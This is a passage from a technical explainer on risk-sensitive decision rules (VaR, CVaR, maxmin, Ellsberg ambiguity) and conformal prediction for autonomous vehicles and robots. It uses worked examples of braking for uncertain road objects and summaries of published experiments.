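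Testing under a moderate shift is more informative. The model rankings under moderate and heavy cloud correlated at τ = 0.72, so a developer who had simulated moderate cloud would have learned a good deal about how the models would rank under heavy cloud. Such a test is less informative about a different kind of shift. The best-calibrated model under moderate cloud ranked only in the middle under motion blur.

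### Putting cases in order

Miscalibrated scores may still rank cases correctly, but on satellite images they stopped doing so as the images became more distorted. The models' average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under heavy cloud. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. With increasing distortion, this gain shrank to nothing, and for a few models it became negative, because too many of the errors were made with high confidence.

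The engineering ensemble did better. Under the hardest shift its intervals were much too narrow, but they still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Multiplying all the widths by a single number could restore the coverage. Choosing that number requires some measured outcomes from the new conditions, unless a number fitted on familiar data also works there, which Lawal and colleagues did not test.

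How much models agree can also indicate how accurate they are across a set of new cases, even when the correct answers are unknown. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement between models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of familiar objects. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images, the correlation was 0.98, although the models' calibration was much worse there. A fleet of cars that had driven through a new city for a week could use agreement to discover that its perception was performing poorly there. Because agreement is averaged over many cases, it would not help a single car facing its first fallen power line.

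## Rules for choosing an action under uncertainty

A car that encounters a fallen power line for the first time has to act on whatever estimate it has. Minimising expected loss treats a 1% probability the same way whether it comes from data on a million similar objects or from the average of five models that disagree. Other rules give extra weight to bad outcomes, or to the models that predict a bad result for the action.

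### Scoring an action

In the earlier example, the object is either an empty bag or something solid, and a collision has a loss of 100 while braking has a loss of 2. The car doesn't know the loss from an action, *X*, in advance.

*Value at risk* is the loss that the car will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If τ is the remaining share of worst cases, here 10%, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X) = \min\{t : \Pr(X \le t) \ge 1-\tau\}$$

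If the object has a 1% chance of being solid, continuing has a value at risk of 0, even if a collision would cause a loss of a million, because nothing happens in 99% of cases. As Simeone points out, value at risk limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity. The value at risk of combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate values. Continuing past one object with a 6% chance of being solid has a value at risk of 0. With two such objects, the chance that at least one is solid is 11.6%, so the value at risk of passing both is 100.

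*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages the losses in the worst share of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \min_v \Big\{ v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-v,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

Setting *v* to the value at risk gives the minimum. For the object with a 1% chance of being solid, the value at risk is 0, so the CVaR of continuing is (1% × 100)/10% = 10. The worst 10% of cases are the 1% in which the car hits something and another 9% in which nothing happens.

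The same figure is the highest expected loss that an imaginary opponent could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/τ, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Here the opponent can raise the chance of a solid object from 1% to 10%, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 10.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022), an Oxford thesis, lists four conditions that a "coherent" measure of risk must meet. An action that never loses more than another must not count as riskier. Adding a fixed loss to every outcome must add the same amount to the risk, and doubling every loss must double the risk. Finally, the risk of two actions together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets all four conditions, and value at risk fails the last. The common measure that adds a variance penalty to the mean loss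 fails the first. For example, an action that loses 0 or 2 at even odds is never worse than one that always loses 2. But its mean loss and variance are both 1, so with a weight of 2 on the variance, its risk is 3, while the risk of the certain loss is 2.

All of these rules start from a single forecast. An agent with a set *Q* of plausible forecasts can instead choose the action whose expected loss is lowest under the least favourable member:

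$$\min_a \max_{q \in Q} \sum_s q(s)\,\ell(s,a)$$

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard justification in 1989. They stated it in gains, so economists know it as *maxmin*, and engineers use the same idea under the name of robust optimisation. (A simpler relative uses a set of possible states, without probabilities, in place of a set of forecasts.)

A less extreme rule applies CVaR to the models. *L*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) is the expected loss of action *a* if model θ is right. The agent averages *L*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) over the models with the highest expected loss, up to a fixed share of the total weight. Within each model it takes the plain average, so only disagreement between models makes it more cautious.

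### Two ensembles with the same average

Suppose all five models in one ensemble forecast a 1% chance that the object is solid. In a second ensemble, four models forecast 0% and the fifth forecasts 5%, so both ensembles average 1%.

| Score | Continue, models agree | Continue, models split | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value at risk, 90% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of outcomes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
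| Expected loss under the worst model | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of models | 1 | 5 | 2 |

A car that minimises expected loss continues in both cases. A car that minimises CVaR over outcomes brakes in both, because it uses only the averaged forecast. A car that follows either of the last two rules brakes only when the models disagree.

Those two rules agree here because the dissenting model makes up 20% of the ensemble and so accounts for all of the worst 10%. In larger ensembles, their decisions can differ. If 99 of 100 models forecast 0% and one forecasts 5%, the worst model gives an expected loss of 5, and a maxmin car brakes. The worst ten models give an average of 0.5, so a car using CVaR over models continues. Adding models can make a maxmin car more cautious but never less, since each new model might be the worst.

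Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 such objects and always continues. If the chance of a collision really is 1% each time, the fleet has about 100 collisions, give or take 20. With the split ensemble, the fleet has a four-in-five chance of no collisions and a one-in-five chance of about 500. The expected total loss is 10,000 in both cases, compared with 20,000 for always braking.

The worst 10% of totals average about 11,800 when the models agree, still well below 20,000, but more than 50,000 when the models are split. So a fleet operator who applies CVaR to the total loss should have the cars continue when the models agree and brake when they are split, the same choices as applying CVaR over models. Applying CVaR to each object separately makes the cars brake in both cases, and when the models agree, this protects against bad luck that averages out over the fleet. Rigter makes a related point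 that robust planning, which takes the worst model but a plain average within it, is natural for a policy that will run many times.

Whether the source of the uncertainty should matter therefore depends on who bears the loss. A passenger who will pass one of these objects has a 1% chance of a collision under either ensemble. The manufacturer or the city bears the combined loss from all collisions, so it has reason to treat the split ensemble as more dangerous.

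Learning along the way weakens that reason. With the split ensemble, a single collision proves that the fifth model is right. If the cars share this immediately and always brake afterward, the expected total loss is about 4,000, far less than under either fixed policy. Even in the one case in five where the fifth model is right, the total is only slightly above the 20,000 for always braking. Caution about models matters most when the fleet can't learn quickly, or when even one collision is unacceptable.

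The one-in-five chance also depends on the ensemble's votes being reliable. Young showed that how much an ensemble's members disagree can depend on their random starting weights, so the true odds of the bad case could be quite different.

### Ellsberg's urns

Economists have long argued over whether unknown odds call for a different kind of decision. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where a decision-maker can put numbers on the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where no relevant frequencies exist or the event is in some sense unique. A driver faces risk in this sense on a familiar bend in January, and uncertainty on first meeting a fallen power line.

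Leonard Savage and others replied that people's bets reveal the probabilities they assign, even to unique events. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a few plausible axioms acts as if they assigned a probability to every event. The most important axiom is the *sure-thing principle*: if two actions have the same result when some event occurs, that result should not affect the choice between them.

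Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), offered a counterexample. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person will draw one ball and can choose between these bets:

| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 |
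| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No probabilities can explain both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and hence that black is more likely than red. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and that payment is the same for both bets within a pair, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle.

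The last column shows that the maxmin rule reproduces the pattern. Someone who uses it scores each bet by the possible mixture of black and yellow that is worst for that bet.

Ellsberg called the missing factor *ambiguity*, which depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the information behind a probability. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known odds over unknown odds with the same average. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept this preference even after the axioms were explained to them. If they had given it up, most people would presumably call the preference a mistake.

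Human choices are a doubtful model for a machine that minimises losses. Ellsberg predicted that people would prefer known odds to unknown ones. Later experiments mostly confirmed this when people stood to gain, but in some studies of losses most people preferred the unknown odds.

### Is it irrational to avoid unknown odds?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because each bet happens once, with no new information in between. They use the same urn to make their argument.

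1. Before the draw, a maxmin agent prefers bet 4 (black or yellow) to bet 3 (red or yellow).
2. After the draw, someone announces whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay.
3. If it isn't, the probability of red lies somewhere between a third and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and two-thirds. The lowest expected prize is now $33 for betting on red and $0 for betting on black, so the agent switches to bet 3.

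The agent thus ends up with the bet it started out liking less, whatever the announcement. If it paid a dollar to postpone its choice until after the announcement, it spent that dollar to get bet 3, which it could have had for free. An agent that foresees the switch would pay not to hear the announcement. It could also force itself to stick to its original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that its later choices can then depend on money it has already spent and can't recover. They suspect that people avoid unknown odds out of a habit that serves them well when an opponent can rig the odds, and that people misapply this habit to an urn that nobody is rigging.

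Both sides appeal to what a reasonable person would stand by on reflection, but they have different situations in mind. Savage kept his choices after considering a single pair of bets, whereas Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an agent that acts repeatedly and receives new information in between. A robot is in the latter situation, so their objection has more force for it than for someone betting once on Ellsberg's urn.

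Defenders of ambiguity aversion can answer that the Bayesian alternative needs a prior and no axiom supplies a good one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Forming reasonable beliefs is most of the problem for a car facing a new kind of object. A single made-up prior could lead the car to act confidently on a number that nobody can defend, while a set of priors would at least show that the priors disagree.

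The fleet can treat its two ensembles differently without ambiguity aversion, though. Suppose a regulator will ban the fleet if it has more than 300 collisions, at an additional loss of 100,000. Continuing then has an expected total loss of 10,000 when the models agree and 30,000 when they are split, compared with 20,000 for braking. An ordinary Bayesian who includes the ban in the losses brakes only when the models are split, and violates none of Savage's axioms. This method is better where a designer can state such consequences and defend the model weights, because it avoids the reversals. The maxmin rule is more attractive where the weights are arbitrary or where an opponent chooses the odds.

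The earlier conclusion that an agent gains nothing by randomising does not hold under maxmin. Suppose a person can bet on either colour from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. In the worst case, a bet on either colour has no chance of winning, but someone who picks the colour by tossing a coin has exactly a 50% chance, whatever is in the urn. Ellsberg mentions that Howard Raiffa let students use such strategies in experiments. Simeone notes that a robot that randomises will act differently in identical situations, which makes it harder to predict.

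### A plan that the agent later rejects

CVaR can cause reversals too, even when every probability is known. Suppose that one day in ten is icy and that the car loses nothing on dry days. On an icy day, it can take a detour and lose 20, or cross a bridge with a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 60.

The night before a trip, the car plans its route to minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes. Icy days make up that 10%. Their average loss is 15 on the bridge and 20 on the detour, so the car plans to cross the bridge if there is ice. In the morning there is ice, and the car recalculates using only the outcomes that are still possible. The average loss over the worst 10% of these is 60 on the bridge and 20 on the detour, so the car switches to the detour, even though its plan already accounted for ice.

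The imaginary opponent helps to explain the reversal. At the 10% level, the opponent can multiply probabilities by up to ten. It uses the full factor to make ice certain, so it cannot also make the bridge more dangerous. When the agent recalculates in the morning, the opponent can multiply probabilities by up to ten again, and this time it can apply the factor to the bridge. An agent that minimises expected loss chooses the bridge both times.

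One remedy is to stick to the plan by tracking how much of the allowance is left. The car's choice then depends on its past, which a passenger might find hard to accept. For example, the car crosses the bridge on an icy morning in a region where ice is rare, but takes the detour at an identical bridge in a region where every day is icy.

The other remedy is to plan by applying CVaR afresh at every step. The car then always takes the detour and never abandons its original plan, but its planning becomes more pessimistic as the number of steps grows. In Rigter's example, a two-step process has four equally likely results, the worst two with losses of 4 and 2. CVaR over the worst half of complete runs is 3, the average of those losses. Taking the worst half at each step leaves only the worst run, with a loss of 4. At the 10% level, applying CVaR at each of five steps means preparing for a run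 of bad luck with a probability of one in 100,000.

### Caution in an agent that learns

An agent that learns as it acts has to plan for what it will learn from its observations. *Bayes-adaptive* planning does this by including the agent's history, and so its current beliefs, in the description of its situation. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) combines this approach with CVaR over the total reward of a task. The imaginary opponent, which has a limited ability to change probabilities, can then make bad models more likely, bad luck more likely within each model, or both. A single setting therefore controls the agent's aversion to both ignorance and chance.

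They tested the method on two small simulated problems. In one, an agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It does not know its chance of winning, but the average under its prior is 91%. In the other, a car crosses a road map where the travel time for each type of road is unknown. Each figure is an average over all 2,000 runs or over the worst share of them, and higher is better.

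| Planner minimises risk over | Betting: all runs | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: all runs | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (maximises the average) | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

The method improved the worst cases as intended, but it gave up large expected gains. At the 3% level, the betting agent kept its 10 units and hardly ever bet, although the odds strongly favoured it. A first bet loses 9% of the time, so losses would fill the worst 3% of cases.

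A planner that replaced the unknown chance of winning with its average did much worse at the 3% level, and its worst 3% of runs ended with nothing. If rounds were independent and the chance of winning were fixed at 91%, the probability of losing all six would be less than one in a million. Under the actual prior, it is about 1.9%, because an agent that loses once is probably playing a bad game. The fleet with the split ensemble has the same problem, since its collisions also happen either all together or not at all.

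Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier applied risk aversion to the models alone. They argue that this suits driving, where the physical system is nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information. For each model μ, they compute the expected total reward *R*<sub>μ</sub>, and then combine the models with a formula that penalises low values when β is negative:

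$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{\beta R_\mu}\big]$$

They also tried CVaR over models, with modest results. On a small grid world, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the neutral one, partly because its uncertainty about the model shrank as it explored. On a problem of pricing financial options, the CVaR agent and the agent with β = −0.001 were "overly cautious", while agents with β of −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a neutral one. More negative values of β should produce more caution, so the noisy training method, whose high variance they acknowledge, probably contributed to this result.

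Such rules generally become less cautious as data accumulates. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR over models at every step and shows that the resulting pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the number of observations of each situation the policy visits grows in proportion to the total, so more driving on dry roads would not justify less caution on ice.

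The most recent successor, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), has separate settings for chance and ignorance. It builds a set of plausible forecasts and minimises CVaR under the least favourable one. The chance setting, τ, is the share of worst outcomes, as before. The ignorance setting, α, determines the size of the set, which includes every forecast that explains the data at least α times as well as the best one. When α = 1, only the best forecast remains and the rule becomes ordinary CVaR. When τ = 1, the rule becomes maxmin, and when both are 1, it minimises expected loss.

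In their driving test, a short route crosses three hazardous cells and beats a longer detour on average, but it crashes on about 27% of drives, or about 10% per cell. The car has seen each hazardous cell only *k* times. If none of those *k* passes ended in a crash, the best estimate of the danger is 0%, and even a car that minimises CVaR drives straight in. But ten passes through a cell with a 10% chance of a crash are all safe 35% of the time. The set of plausible crash probabilities *p* after *k* safe passes satisfies

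$$(1-p)^k \ge \alpha$$

With α = 5%, for example, the set contains every probability up to 26% after ten safe passes, and every probability up to 3% after a hundred. The car that used such sets never crashed, no matter how few passes it had observed.

This is good evidence that CVaR alone does not protect an agent from ignorance. The evidence that the combined rule strikes the right balance is weaker, because the test included no shortcut that looked doubtful but was safe, so a car that always took the detour would have done equally well.

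The car in this test also had an exact count of how often it had seen each cell. For images, Löhr and colleagues count training examples by how similar their internal activations in the network are, and enlarge the set where there are few similar examples. On distorted pictures of blood cells, their sets grew as accuracy fell, while those of competing methods barely changed. On distorted tissue images, the full method matched or beat the competing methods on CVaR at every severity, with little increase in average loss when the distortion was milder. It still depends on unusual inputs producing unusual activations, so a full sack that looks empty would get a small set and a confident forecast.

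An agent can also acquire attitudes to risk and ambiguity in training, without an explicit rule. DeepMind's *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that agents with memory, trained on many tasks, end up indifferent to both. The researchers changed the training to make agents sensitive to them. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind shows how AI can deal with uncertainty*, an agent learned its attitude to ambiguity from several advisers who tended to disagree in novel situations. In one test, an agent trained to seek ambiguity picked up more marbles of unknown value than its competitor. It collected more bad marbles, but also many more good ones, which a more cautious agent would have missed.

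### How much caution, and who decides?

For a single choice between continuing and braking, picking a CVaR level has the same effect as changing the losses. Averaging over the worst 10% of outcomes multiplies the weight of a rare collision by ten, which lowers the braking threshold from 2% to 0.2%. At the 1% level, the threshold is 0.02%. The forecaster that used the cameras to sort 1,000 objects cut the car's total expected loss to 290. At the 1% level, its forecasts would not affect the car's decisions, because even the safest object had a 0.1% chance of being solid. The car would brake for all 1,000, and the total would be 2,000.

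The size of a set of plausible forecasts matters just as much. Suppose the car has data on 1,000 comparable objects, ten of them solid. Simeone gives a general formula for a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence with two possible states, the set extends 4.7 percentage points either side of the observed frequency, cut off at zero. In the worst case, the probability that the object is solid is 5.7%, so the car brakes. A standard interval for simple proportions, from the same data at the same confidence, has an upper limit of about 1.8%, so the car continues. Both sets are valid, but the general formula is so loose for rare events that the car would need data on about 22,000 objects before it could continue.

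Some cautious settings leave an agent unable to do anything useful unless it can turn to a trusted mentor or a harmless alternative. A developer therefore has to report how much the caution reduces performance in ordinary use, as well as the accidents it prevents. In the experiments of Rigter and colleagues, the most cautious planner gave up 83% of the average return in the betting game and 41% in the driving task. A 41% loss could be worth accepting if the worst runs represent deaths, but not if they represent late arrivals.

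No theorem determines the level, so a person has to choose it. Rigter suggests that a patient choosing between an aggressive and a gentle treatment should decide by their own attitude to risk. That works because the patient gets both the benefit and the harm. On the road, the passenger gains from a car that rarely brakes, but a pedestrian may be hit. A passenger who set the level would also be setting it for other people, which is a good reason to have a regulator set the minimum.

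## Prediction sets with a statistical guarantee

Value at risk and the other rules for cautious choice start from probabilities, and a car's probabilities may be wrong. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, turns any forecaster's output into a *prediction set*, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called its *coverage*. The coverage holds even if the forecaster is poor, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

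### Ninety-nine old objects and a new one

Suppose a car sorts objects on the road into bags, boxes, tyres and concrete blocks, and its developer wants a coverage of 90%.

1. The developer sets aside 99 objects that played no part in training and finds out what each one was.
2. Each object gets a score for how badly the forecaster did, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome. A bag that the forecaster called a bag with 95% confidence scores 0.05.
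3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new object, the car works out the score that each possible outcome would have if it were true. The set contains every outcome that scores no more than 0.85, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 15%.

If the forecast is 60% bag, 25% box, 10% tyre and 5% concrete block, the set is {bag, box}. If the forecast is 96% bag, the set is {bag}.

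The 100 objects, old and new, are *exchangeable* if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new object's true score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the true outcome only if that score is above the 90th smallest of the old ones, and so has rank 91 or higher. The probability of this is 10% if no scores are tied, and ties can only lower it.

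This argument holds however good or bad the forecaster is. A bad forecaster produces high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger. Its sets still have 90% coverage, but they may include nearly every option.

The 90% is an average, though. With any one batch of 99 objects, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also vary widely between kinds of object. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of easy objects and 45% of hard ones, and one object in ten is hard, the overall coverage is exactly 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of the same pattern in language models, with too much coverage on easy prompts and too little on hard ones. It adds that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for each individual prompt from finite data without strong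 assumptions. A developer can calibrate separately for groups picked in advance, such as day and night, but each group needs its own calibration cases.

### From a set to an action

A prediction set doesn't tell the car what to do. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, it contains no quantitative assessment of risk. An obvious rule is to treat every outcome in the set *C* as possible and choose the action with the smallest worst loss:

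$$\min_a \max_{s \in C} \ell(s,a)$$

This *max-min* rule is maxmin applied to a set of outcomes instead of a set of forecasts. In the bag-or-solid example, with losses of 100 for a collision and 2 for braking, the car continues if its prediction set is {bag} and brakes if the set includes "solid".

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent minimising value at risk loses nothing by acting this way, as long as the set is well chosen. Simeone gives a short proof for a single observation with known probabilities, shown below at the 90% level.

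1. Take any set with at least 90% coverage, and any action. Whenever the true state is in the set, the loss is no more than the action's worst loss in the set. The action's value at risk therefore can't exceed that worst loss.
2. Now take the action with the lowest value at risk, *v*, and collect all the states in which it loses *v* or less. By the definition of value at risk, these states have a total probability of at least 90%, so they form a valid set.
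3. On this set, the max-min rule finds an action with a worst loss of *v* or less, since the action from step 2 is available. By step 1, its value at risk is also *v* or less, and no action has a lower one.

Kiyani and colleagues extend the result to coverage that holds only on average over observations, the kind conformal prediction provides. The agent can then distribute its overall allowance for error unevenly, leaving outcomes out of the set for the observations where this most reduces the worst loss. Their algorithm uses the forecaster to decide which outcomes to leave out and the calibration cases to ensure the coverage, so the coverage still holds when a poor forecaster makes the decisions worse.

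Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on chest X-rays, where the possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility under a calibrated forecast gave the highest average utility, but it meant doing nothing for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. At an error rate of 2%, their algorithm cut that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. They built the table of utilities with help from an AI system, so the trade-off might differ with a hospital's own values.

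An average over all decisions can still hide a dangerous action. Imagine a car that brakes for 900 of 1,000 objects and hits every one of the other 100. It kept to its stated worst loss in 90% of cases, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each action:

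$$\Pr(\text{loss} \le \text{stated worst loss} \mid \text{action } a) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here α is the allowed error rate, such as 10%. The problem is circular because the sets determine which action the car takes, and the actions determine the groups in which the sets must have enough coverage. Zhu and colleagues solve this by using a separate threshold for each action, which limits the method to a short list of actions.

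Their link to value at risk holds in only one direction. Good sets always yield a policy that meets the guarantee, but the best such policy may not come from any sets. For instance, an ideal policy could give a specialised treatment only to the few patients it clearly suits, while the method gives some of them a safe default because they resemble patients the treatment would harm. On medical diagnosis and film recommendation, the method reduced the error rate of each action and kept utility competitive. But even this stronger guarantee would let the car hit ten of the 100 objects it drives towards, for a loss of 1,000, whereas braking for all of them would have lost 200.

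### Disasters rarer than the error rate

Suppose that 1% of objects are solid and the rest are bags. A set that always lists only "bag" is right 99% of the time, so it more than meets a 90% guarantee. The worst loss from continuing within that set is 0, so the car drives on even when the object is solid. Value at risk at the 90% level would also be 0, because it ignores losses that occur less than 10% of the time.

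The developer can ask for a lower error rate, but that takes data. With *n* calibration cases, the threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this rank is higher than *n*, there is no such score, and the set has to include every outcome. A useful guarantee therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

The minimum is 9 cases for an error rate of 10%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. With only that many cases, the threshold is the largest score in the batch, so a single extreme case determines it for every later set.

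A low error rate may not be enough either. The earlier forecaster gives 900 objects a 0.1% chance of being solid and the other 100 a 9.1% chance. At an error rate of 2%, standard conformal sets contain only "bag" for all 1,000 objects. These sets are wrong only 1% of the time, but nearly all the errors fall on the 100 doubtful objects. The car never brakes, so its expected total loss is 1,000. Braking for those 100 objects would reduce it to 290.

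One remedy is to calibrate only on solid objects, so that the prediction sets of at least 90% of them include "solid". With this forecaster, 91% of the solid objects are among the doubtful 100, so with plenty of calibration data the car would brake for exactly those 100 and lose 290. But the data are hard to get, because finding even the minimum of nine solid objects means examining about 900 objects, and a stable threshold takes many more.

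Another remedy is to count the losses outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, imagine an opponent who can choose any probabilities that respect the coverage. The opponent puts a probability of 1 − α on the worst outcome in the set and α on the worst one outside it. Write ℓ<sub>in</sub> and ℓ<sub>out</sub> for the two losses from an action. Its expected loss is then at most

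$$\ell_{\text{in}} + \alpha \max(\ell_{\text{out}} - \ell_{\text{in}},\, 0)$$

If the set is {bag} at an error rate of 10%, continuing scores 0 + 10% × 100 = 10. Braking scores 2, so the car brakes. It continues only if the error rate is below 2%, the same threshold as with expected loss.

The derivation assumes that the coverage holds for each observation, but conformal sets guarantee it only on average. With standard sets at an error rate of 1.5%, the car would still drive towards the 100 doubtful objects. Wang and Dobriban therefore also take the losses into account when choosing the sets. For this forecaster at 1.5%, their construction keeps "solid" in the set for the doubtful objects and drops it for the rest, and the total is again 290. The quality of these decisions depends on the forecaster's probabilities being right, although the coverage would hold even if they were wrong.

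In their experiments, their method helped more when severe mistakes carried larger losses. On the X-ray task with its original losses, it made fewer critical mistakes than the method of Kiyani and colleagues, but its average loss was slightly higher. When they multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, the older method's losses rose sharply at higher error rates, while the new method's losses stayed stable and it made almost no critical mistakes. They found a similar pattern in a toy driving task built from dashboard-camera images.

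### When the new cases come from elsewhere

An unfamiliar situation breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the new object comes from a district with harder objects, its score is more likely to rank high than low. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a small change can be enough to break the guarantee. Its experiments calibrated language models that answered questions alone, then let them read other models' answers. When those answers were unanimously wrong, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall coverage that an operator would monitor was still 76%.

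If the inputs have changed but nothing else has, the developer can *reweight* the old cases. Suppose snow appears in 20% of the calibration images and 80% of the new ones. Each snowy case then counts four times as much, and each clear one a quarter as much. The developer reads the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the coverage if the weights are right. Reweighting doesn't help if the calibration data contain no snow, or if a snowy road is more slippery in the new city than in the old one.

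A developer who can't reweight may still be able to limit the damage. Let *d* be the largest difference between the old and new conditions in the probability of any event, a quantity known as the *total variation distance*. One such event is that the set contains the true outcome, so

$$\text{coverage under the new conditions} \ge 1 - \alpha - d$$

If *d* is 5%, a 90% prediction set still has at least 85% coverage. This bound holds for any kind of shift, but using it requires knowing the shift's size, *d*. If all the new inputs are of a kind that never occurred before, *d* is 100% and the bound guarantees no coverage.

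*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs neither weights nor a known *d*. The system makes its sets larger after each miss and smaller after each success. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target on any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary picks. But the system has to find out the true outcome each time. Long-run coverage is also a weak property, because a car could reach 90% coverage without learning anything about the road if it listed every outcome for nine objects in every ten and none for the tenth.

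### Controlling the average loss over time

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the sets and adjust the decisions directly. A single number λ controls how boldly the agent acts. After each decision, the agent observes its loss ℓ<sub>*t*</sub>, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and compares it with a target ε:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

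A loss above the target makes the agent more cautious, and a loss below it makes the agent bolder. The step size η sets how fast it reacts. Adding up the updates over *t* decisions gives

$$\text{average loss} = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{t+1}}{\eta t}$$

The average can exceed the target by much only if λ falls very far. To rule this out, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe setting, λ<sub>safe</sub>. If λ stays at or below it for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target, so λ stops falling. It follows that

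$$\text{average loss} \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, with no assumption that the future resembles the past.

Suppose the car continues when the stated probability of a solid object is below λ. A collision now has a loss of 1 and braking a loss of 0.02. Let the target be 0.03, the starting λ 0.02 and the step size 0.01. The safe setting is 0, at which the car always brakes, and *K* is 1. The bound on the average loss is then 0.03 + 3/*t*. After 1,000 objects, the bound is 0.033. After ten, it is 0.33, which allows three collisions, and over the first three objects it allows a collision with every one. Three early collisions would push λ below zero, and the car would then brake for about the next 90 objects.

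The target also can't be lower than the loss under the safe setting, so the theorem can't guarantee the car a lower average loss than it would get by always braking. The benefit is that the car may do better when its forecasts are good, and its average loss stays bounded when they aren't.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowded area in drone footage of real pedestrians. They used a method intended to keep the robot, on average, at least two metres from the nearest person.

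| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids adaptive prediction sets (three settings) | 25–27 s | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, in all three |
| Adjusts λ, smallest step size | 20 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, three larger step sizes | 16–17 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.1–1.3 m | No |
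| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | No |

Adjusting λ was faster than using prediction sets because the sets grew after any wrong prediction, even about a pedestrian far from the robot's path. Sometimes they grew so large that the robot stopped and people walked into it. In the run with the smallest step size, the average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but the robot still hit someone. A target for the average over time therefore suits failures that are frequent but do little harm, such as dropped items. In another simulation, a robot picking items from a conveyor belt learned from its failed grasps and kept them below a target of 5% without knowing how failures depended on the belt's speed.

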